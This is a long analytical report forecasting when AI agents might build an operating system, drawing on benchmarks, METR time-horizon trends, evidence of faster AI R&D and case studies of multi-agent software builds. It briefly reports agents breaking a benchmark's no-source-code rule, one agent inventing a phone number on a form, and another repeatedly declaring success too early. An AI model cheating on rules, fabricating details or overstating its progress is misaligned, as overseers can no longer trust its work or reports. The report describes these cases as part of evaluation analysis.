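Several benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the task of writing an operating system, because the agent starts without any source code. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a finished program and its user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The median original has 8,635 lines of code, and a median of 770 hidden tests check each copy. The agent can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the source code or use the internet.

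None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. This result probably understates what the models could do, because the runs were so short and inexpensive. Opus 4.7 runs averaged 93 model requests and $3.81 per program, although the limit was 1,000 steps. Google reports spending $917 on its operating system, about 240 times as much.

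ProgramBench also shows how hard it is to enforce a "from scratch" rule. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reproduces instructions for the benchmark that forbid finding the source code, installing the original program, putting a wrapper around it, or even downloading it as a dependency and reading the saved copy. When the ProgramBench researchers allowed internet access but kept the ban on cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the runs by three of the four models tested for cheating. Looking up source code was by far the most common violation. The judges disagreed on about half of the tasks for those models, so a company that gives its agents internet access can't easily show that they wrote an operating system from scratch.

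Agents did much better in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026. It gives them a written description of the software, a list of the functions and commands it must offer, and an empty folder. One of the 17 tasks is to write a program that reads settings files in the TOML format. An agent has two hours and must pass every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the tasks with one scaffold and 12 with another. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 and 11. Each agent tried each task only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

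The 0% result in May and the 88% result in October are not directly comparable. The later models are stronger, but Zero2Repo also provides a written specification, and its first 11 tasks were deliberately taken from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training.

The time limits are also growing. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark of 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. In one, the agent has to rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig.

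The programs in ProgramBench and Zero2Repo all run on a working operating system. The agents work in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host computer's kernel. A crashed program therefore usually leaves an error message, unlike a crashed kernel. A benchmark for kernels would need to boot each agent's code in an emulator, and one for drivers would also need real or simulated devices.

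### Five differences

| | Repairing a project (SWE-bench) | Writing a program (ProgramBench, Zero2Repo) | Writing an operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One fix or feature | Up to 6 hours in ProgramBench and 2 in Zero2Repo | 12 hours for Google's 93 agents, eight days for Anthropic's 1,000 |
| Existing structure | A complete, working project | A program to imitate or a written specification | Whatever the prompt specifies and the model remembers |
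| Tests | Hidden tests, plus any that the project already has | Hidden tests; in ProgramBench, also the original program to compare with | Mostly tests that the agent writes itself, plus programs such as Doom |
| Coupling between parts | The existing design limits what a change can affect | Parts of one program depend on each other | A fault in memory management, interrupts or locking can break any other part |
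| Contact with hardware | None | None | Emulated devices at first, then at least one physical machine |

The most important difference may be who writes the tests. A developer who repairs Django can run the project's existing tests and see at once whether something else has broken. An agent that writes a new kernel also has to write the tests. If it misunderstands how an interrupt works, it may make the same mistake in both the kernel and the test, so the test passes even though the kernel is wrong.

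Undetected mistakes also add up over a long project. Suppose an operating system takes 200 pieces of work and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, its chance of finishing without any is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If it finds and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent. But the example shows how an agent could score 98% on short repairs and still nearly always fail at a long project if it doesn't notice its mistakes.

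An agent that starts from nothing also has to do work that a repair never requires. *MindForge* (2026) lists several examples: working out the full specification, designing the architecture and writing tests to expose the agent's own bugs. In ProgramBench, the models tended to put nearly everything in one large file, unlike the people who wrote the original programs. That may be harmless in a small tool, but it would be awkward for dozens of agents working on a kernel at the same time.

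### Are the component skills the same?

The main counterargument is that a large project consists of small jobs. Once a basic kernel boots, the agent spends most of its time reading error messages, finding the causes, changing a few lines and trying again, which is almost exactly what SWE-bench measures. On this view, a model that gets better at repairs will also get better at building operating systems, as long as its scaffold divides the work sensibly.

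Zero2Repo provides some support for this. Yang, Shi and colleagues could fully grade 121 of the failed attempts, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. In most of these cases, the agent had designed and written a nearly complete program with a few faults left to repair. Another 51 attempts never received a complete grade, for example because the agent ran out of time, so managing a long job was a separate weakness.

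MaxHarms tolerates some bugs, so a few remaining faults might not matter for the Manifold question, depending on where they are. A parser is still useful if it mishandles one date format, but a kernel that mishandles one kind of interrupt may restart the computer before anything appears on the screen.

Training data also affects the comparison. A model that remembers a SWE-bench fix gets a misleading score, because the benchmark is supposed to measure how well it solves new problems. But MaxHarms's criteria allow a model to use what it remembers about how existing kernels are organised. An operating system may therefore be easier for a model to build than an unfamiliar program of the same size, so ProgramBench could make the task look harder than it is.

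The component skills seem to carry over to programs of moderate size, at least when someone has written down what the program should do. The benchmarks provide much less evidence about whether an agent can find its own mistakes in a system where one fault can appear almost anywhere. None of the benchmarks described here tests the agent's code on physical devices.

### Single documented runs

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate AI ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a company to train its models on, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, because running hundreds of tasks leaves little money for each and because an agent may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a CAPTCHA on a website.

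The paper recommends adding open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and study in detail what it does. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An evaluation in an isolated environment can still qualify, and the paper counts the C compiler built by Carlini's agents as an example. That project cost about $20,000, so repeating it hundreds of times would be impractical.

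In their own trial, the researchers told an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, for $25. People had to step in five times, but only one of those was the agent's fault, when it couldn't find login details it had already received. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing. The researchers would have missed both problems if they had recorded only whether Apple accepted the app.

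Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for such evaluations. Applied to an unattended build of an operating system, they would mean the following:

- **State what the run measures.** The developers should say whether they are claiming a bootable kernel, a desktop prototype or something more.
- **Record every human intervention.** If someone restarts a stuck agent, the report should say when and why.
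- **Analyse and publish the logs.** Outsiders could then look for copied code and for tests that the agent weakened to make them pass.
- **Monitor the run as it happens.** A second agent could raise an alarm if the first one downloads the Linux source code.
- **Do practice runs.** These reveal faults in the scaffold or the emulator before the real attempt.
- **Report the cost.** Readers can then judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more.

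Google reported its costs, but Rabanser and colleagues, who all also worked on the open-world paper, criticise its account for falling short on several of the other points.

Even a well-documented success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. If an agent can build a working system in only 5% of attempts, a company that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success to announce. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where possible. The Manifold question is about whether an AI can do the task, so one success might settle it, but someone who wants to use such an agent would also need to know how often it fails.

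Rabanser and colleagues go further and call benchmark evaluation "effectively impossible" for tasks like building an operating system, partly because of the cost. This claim now looks too strong for a build of the size Google reported. Testing 18 combinations of model and scaffold five times each would take 90 attempts. At $917 per attempt, that would cost about $83,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. FrontierSWE already runs each model five times on tasks with a longer time limit than Google's 12 hours. Grading would be harder, because someone would have to install all 90 operating systems on a real computer and try to use them.

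## How long would it take people, and when would the trend in task length reach that?

We can measure the length of any software task, from a small repair to a whole operating system, by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR has measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If people need 2,000 hours to write an operating system, we can extend this trend to estimate when it would reach 2,000 hours. That date is uncertain because all the numbers used to calculate it are uncertain.

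### How much human work does an operating system take?

Few operating system projects record working hours, so the figures here are rough estimates based on how many people worked on each project and for how long. They count a full-time year of work by one person as 2,000 hours.

The smallest kernels take months. MIT developed xv6, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, in the summer of 2006. Linus Torvalds, then a student, began the project that became Linux around April 1991 and released version 0.01 that September, with about 10,000 lines. If he worked on it full-time, he spent roughly 900 hours, including time learning how the processor worked. Linux 0.01 supported little hardware beyond Torvalds's own computer, and compiling it required another operating system, Minix.

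No well-documented project stopped at the second level, a system that runs one demanding program. A programmer who already had something like xv6 would need to add graphics, a usable timer, keyboard input and the file functions that Doom uses. A fair guess is that this would take a few more months.

SerenityOS is the best guide to the third level, the desktop prototype. Andreas Kling started it in October 2018 and did most of the early work alone. A year later it had windows, networking and desktop programs. That suggests 2,000 to 4,000 hours of work by someone who had already spent years writing browser code professionally. But SerenityOS ran mainly in an emulator, so a desktop prototype on a physical machine might take longer.

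For larger systems, one can estimate the labour from the amount of code. A well-known formula is the basic version of COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. For a small team doing familiar work, it gives:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

Linux 1.0, released in March 1994, had about 176,000 lines of code. The formula gives 548 person-months for it, which is 46 person-years or about 90,000 hours. But for Linux 0.01 the formula gives 28 person-months, about five times as long as Torvalds took. Boehm fitted it to organised projects with planning, documentation and formal testing, and a gifted programmer working alone can skip much of that. The true figure for Linux 1.0 could therefore be nearer 20,000 hours. Both estimates cover only a kernel, and Linux users got their windowing system and most of their programs from other projects.

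Volunteers began Haiku in 2001 to recreate an earlier system, BeOS, and released the first beta version in 2018. If ten of them averaged ten hours a week, they would have spent about 88,000 hours on it by then. Microsoft needed far more hours for Windows NT, which it developed from late 1988 to July 1993. By most accounts, the first release had four to five million lines of code, and the team grew to around 200 developers by the end. If the team averaged 100 developers over that period, they would have worked nearly a million hours, not counting testers.

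| Level | Closest human examples | Rough labour in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bootable kernel | xv6, Linux 0.01 | 500–2,000 |
| Single-application system | No close match | 1,000–3,000 |
| Desktop prototype | SerenityOS after one year | 2,000–10,000 |
| Daily-use system | Haiku, Windows NT | 100,000 to over a million |

Even these wide ranges could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and they leave out everyone who started an operating system and gave up. Errors in the labour estimate change the forecast only modestly, because if the true figure is twice as high, the trend needs just one more doubling to reach it.

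### How does METR measure task length?

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. METR then has each AI agent try every task six times and looks for runs in which the agent cheated.

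The next step is to fit a curve to the results. It relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

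The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.41. For a ten-hour task, the curve predicts a 39% chance of success. That task is more than twice as long as the 50% horizon, but the predicted chance of success is only 11 percentage points lower.

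Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which means it has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. Google's build also took 12 hours, but that is elapsed time, which a time horizon doesn't measure, so the match is a coincidence.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of task that several models could complete: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the set. When METR added an early version of Claude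 Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

METR has since extended its measurements to longer and more open-ended work, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Both numbers come second-hand, from the news site The Information. Faisal adds that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so METR got past the 16-hour limit partly by giving up timed human attempts.

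### When would the trend reach an operating system?

The forecast also needs a doubling time, which depends on the years counted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Four months is a reasonable middle value and is close to the figure since 2024.

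The number of doublings needed is log₂(L/h), where *L* is the human labour and *h* is the current horizon. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours is a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 29 months, so counting from February 2026, the trend would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028. Reaching 10,000 hours takes 9.7 doublings.

For the 80% horizon, the table starts in March 2026 at 4 hours, the value that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the same doubling times as for the 50% horizon, because METR finds very similar trends at both levels.

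| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% | 10,000 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours at 80% | 10,000 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | June 2028 | May 2028 | December 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | May 2029 | March 2029 | December 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2030 | April 2031 | January 2031 | April 2032 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by two to three and a half years. Raising the labour estimate from 2,000 to 10,000 hours delays the date by only nine months at the middle rate. The noise in the starting value moves the date by a similar amount. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the middle date for 2,000 hours moves from July to December 2028, and if it was 66 hours, it moves to about September 2027.

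Starting from the November figures instead gives nearly the same answer. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen in May 2028. The rise from 12 to 40 hours in seven months also fits a doubling time of four months, although METR used different tasks for the two values.

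Google and Anthropic both reported their operating systems in 2026, before every date in the table. Either those systems represent less labour than the figures used here, or at least one assumption behind the calculation is wrong.

### Is an operating system one long task?

METR counts something as a long task only if people couldn't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts.

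Only some of the work of building an operating system is easy to divide. The scheduler, interrupts and memory manager depend on one another and are hard to separate. But once someone has settled how drivers connect to the kernel, one agent can write the disk driver while another writes the keyboard driver. Suppose the largest piece that can't be divided would take a person 300 hours. At the middle rate, the trend would reach that length after 4.6 doublings, in about September 2027, ten months before it reaches 2,000 hours. A person or an AI system would still have to divide the work correctly, which is itself difficult.

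The same problem makes the largest labour figures almost meaningless on METR's scale. At four months per doubling, the trend would reach a million hours in July 2031. But a million hours is 500 years of work for one person, so nobody has ever done a task of that length alone. Microsoft's figure includes the time hundreds of people spent coordinating with one another and supporting a wide range of hardware. An AI system might avoid some of that work, and the Manifold question doesn't require most of it.

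METR also measures single agents in a fairly ordinary setup that limits how much text each run can generate, whereas Google used 93 agents and Anthropic used 1,000. If a large team of agents can do things that a single agent can't, the trend in single-agent horizons gives dates that are too late.

Differences in expertise call for an adjustment in the other direction. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of the particular task, and METR thinks they are slower than professionals who do such work every day. Naam mentions estimates of the gap as large as tenfold. Kling was closer to the professional, so 2,000 of Kling's hours might correspond to many more of a METR contractor's. A tenfold difference would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the middle rate. That is probably too large a correction for a project of this length, because a newcomer, as Torvalds was when he started, would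 gain expertise over a year of work on a kernel.

### Will the trend hold for longer and messier work?

The reason to extend the trend is that it has held so far. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves with the results up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It also sees no sign of a slowdown. But a steady rise from seconds to a work week doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue to a year. Some of its recent speed may come from companies using a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They can't increase that share indefinitely.

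Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics and cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November results are consistent with this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

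Data from inside AI companies suggest a shorter time horizon than METR's chart does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore perhaps two or three hours, while METR measured about a week for similar models. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, which is probably the closest of OpenAI's examples to operating system work.

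Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2, which directed Anthropic's operating system build.

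If the right starting point for an operating system were 2.5 hours in October 2026 instead of 40 hours in September, the middle date for reaching 2,000 hours would move to around the end of 2029. There are two reasons not to move it that far. First, an operating system is easier to specify and check than most office work or research, even though tests such as Doom miss some faults. Second, Naam's evidence is stronger on how capable AI systems are than on how fast they are improving. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. But the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long.

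### How often does the agent have to succeed?

Someone who wants an agent to write operating systems on demand would care about the 80% columns, and would probably want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately. For the Manifold question, though, one success among many attempts might be enough.

METR's curve makes this difference look enormous. With Opus 4.5's slope, the success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer that an agent still has a 5% chance of completing tasks about 150 times as long as its 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had the same slope, its 5% horizon would already have been about 1,800 hours in February 2026. A company that made 20 independent attempts at a task that long could then probably have announced a success more than two years before the middle date in the table.

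This calculation is unreliable for two reasons. METR fitted the curve to tasks that were mostly much shorter, so no data support its shape at 1,800 hours. Repeated attempts are also not independent. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is therefore gradual partly because tasks differ, and not just because of luck. If a model can do only 5% of year-long tasks, trying one of the other 95% twenty times won't help.

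The date therefore depends a lot on whether an operating system is easy or hard for AI models compared with other tasks that take people as long. It may be easy, because models can draw on the kernels and textbooks in their training data. This is the most likely reason the extrapolated date would be too late, and METR's average over many different tasks can't rule it out. A year-long task with no such published record, such as designing a new kind of processor, might stay out of reach for much longer.

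A company can also spend more on a single attempt instead of making several, but other work by METR suggests that this has limits. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. Agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300 at most, and some models were not cheaper at any budget. Speeding up a heavily optimised program is harder than starting a new one, where early progress is easy. But the later stages of building an operating system, such as fixing rare crashes and supporting awkward hardware, may be more like METR's test.

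### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. If AI models help to build better models, the doubling time could keep getting shorter. METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after spending from 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.)

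METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

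A faster rise doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the reason. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of that comes from researchers working with AI assistants, not from models doing research alone. Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress.

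Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, which there is some reason to trust. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has also criticised Anthropic before, writing in May 2026 that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

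METR was similarly cautious about the most dramatic number in its own report, which it treats as very weak evidence. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They answered quickly, in informal polls, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

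METR also lists reasons why its main estimate could be off. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. But METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

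Doubling times measured in 2026 already include whatever speed-up had reached the released models, so it would be a mistake to halve every interval in the table because of this report. The forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the doubling time starts at four months in February 2026 and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the trend reaches 2,000 hours after about 22 months instead of 29, around the end of 2027, and 10,000 hours in spring 2028. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that even a modest continuing acceleration would bring the middle dates forward to roughly those for an 89-day doubling time. A deliberate slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for while METR was still examining the company's data, would push the dates back.

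## How can agents write large programs without supervision?

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything an agent reads or writes takes up space in that window, including source files, error messages and its own reasoning. Writing a large program produces far more text than any model's window can hold, so an agent can't build an operating system in one continuous session. The scaffold has to split the work into many sessions, and the model starts each one with no memory of the earlier ones.

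### The general method

Most large builds by agents use some version of these steps:

1. **Split the goal into milestones.** For a kernel, these might be printing a message at startup, then handling interrupts, then switching between two programs. Each milestone needs a test that shows when an agent has reached it.
2. **Give each agent its own copy of the code.** The shared version is kept in git, so one agent's half-finished edits don't stop the others from compiling theirs.
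3. **Claim a task.** An agent announces what it is working on, so that no other agent does the same work.
4. **Merge.** The agent fetches the changes that others have finished and combines them with its own. If two agents changed the same lines, it has to decide what the combined version should look like.
5. **Test the combined version.** Two changes can each work alone and fail together.
6. **Hand over in writing.** Before its context window fills up, the agent records what it finished, what it tried without success and what remains. A fresh agent reads these notes and continues.

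At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini used a very simple version of this method for the C compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git rejected the second agent's file, and that agent had to choose another task. When a session ended, a loop started a new one in a fresh container with the same prompt. The prompt included an instruction to keep progress files up to date, and each new agent used these files to orient itself.

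Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents. Long test output would fill the context window, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents keep poor track of time and would run tests for hours, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them.

Newer models need fewer handovers. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition says earlier models could stay on task for at most an hour, while Claude Fable 5 once made real progress for eight hours overnight. This is a customer's account in marketing material, and even eight hours is a small part of a build that takes a week or more.

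### A C compiler, checked against an existing one

Carlini's 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly ten tokens a line, the finished compiler contains about one million, so the agents produced about 140 tokens for every one in the compiler. The rest went into reasoning, commands, tests and code that they later replaced.

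The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles Doom, the emulator QEMU and the database SQLite, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, was generally impressed by the code.

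Carlini's post for Anthropic also lists what the compiler couldn't do. A PC processor needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start Linux, and Linux limits it to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC, the standard free compiler, for that part. It also had no reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration. Some projects still failed to compile, and the compiled programs ran more slowly than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off.

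GCC also served as the test oracle. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test, but compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and having the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled.

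Suppose an agent compiles 64 of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the kernel fails. The agent recompiles 32 of them with GCC. If the kernel now works, the fault is in those 32; otherwise it is in the other 32. After six rounds, one file is left. Because each agent started with different files, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another search.

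The compiler wasn't an unattended build by the definition used here. The agents wrote all the code, but Carlini guided them by watching for mistakes and designing new tests in response.

### Cursor's browser, with a weaker check

Cursor's browser, FastRender, was much larger and much more controversial. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind it, says he first used a single agent, which lost track of its plan and kept stopping to declare success. He then tried several agents with equal roles, which coordinated through one shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they often failed to release the lock, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. They also kept to small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

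In the final design, planners divide the work and can create more planners for parts of it, but they write no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers. It then sends the planner a written report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings. Lin had tried an agent that checked and merged all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

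On 14 January 2026, Lin announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents had worked on the browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin later told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works".

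Two days after the announcement, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile Cursor's browser and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). They also checked 100 earlier versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Lin's explanation is that Cursor allowed small errors on purpose, because when every change had to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole team and many agents would rush to fix it at once. Lin concedes that such a system needs a final clean-up before release.

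Lin then added a newer version that did build. In the demonstration for Willison, the browser loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly, but well enough to use. So embedding-shapes was probably wrong to suspect that the browser had never worked, but right that Cursor should have pointed readers to a working version.

Critics also disputed that the agents had built it "from scratch". The agents had chosen nearly all the outside libraries themselves, including Taffy, which calculates parts of a page's layout. One agent imported an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, as a stopgap because other agents hadn't finished writing their own. An agent also decided to switch JavaScript off for the demonstration. Lin blames the instructions, which didn't say what the agents had to write themselves. For a later run, Cursor listed the forbidden libraries, and Lin reports that this corrected the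 problem. An operating system project would need a similar list to settle in advance whether agents may use libraries like FatFs.

Other critics complained about bloat. Red Hot Cyber puts FastRender at about three million lines, while Ladybird and Servo, two browser projects that do much more, have around one million each. Soon afterwards, embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days and got a simple browser in 20,000 lines. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found the result very impressive. The two builds aren't directly comparable, because a person guided the single agent and its browser left images and text to the operating system. But the result suggests that the number of agents or lines of code is a poor guide to what a build has achieved.

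During a run, nobody could steer Cursor's agents, though Lin could stop them. Between runs, Lin rewrote the instructions to correct what had gone wrong. A company could truthfully describe the last run as unattended even though Lin had spent weeks learning what to put in its prompt.

### The Bun port, with more than a million checks

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust by hand. About 64 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000.

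Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. The agents then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors and a fourth corrected them. The agents then translated the remaining files the same way.

None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the scaffold grouped by component and divided among the agents. Once the program compiled, the agents reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

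Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the port passed all of the tests' nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. The port still introduced 19 known faults. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust removes the whole check from the version that users receive. One of these checks contained code that a feature needed, so the feature worked in development and broke after release.

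Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so outside evidence is useful. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the port to its users. But Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and repeatedly changed their instructions, so this wasn't an unattended build either.

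| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
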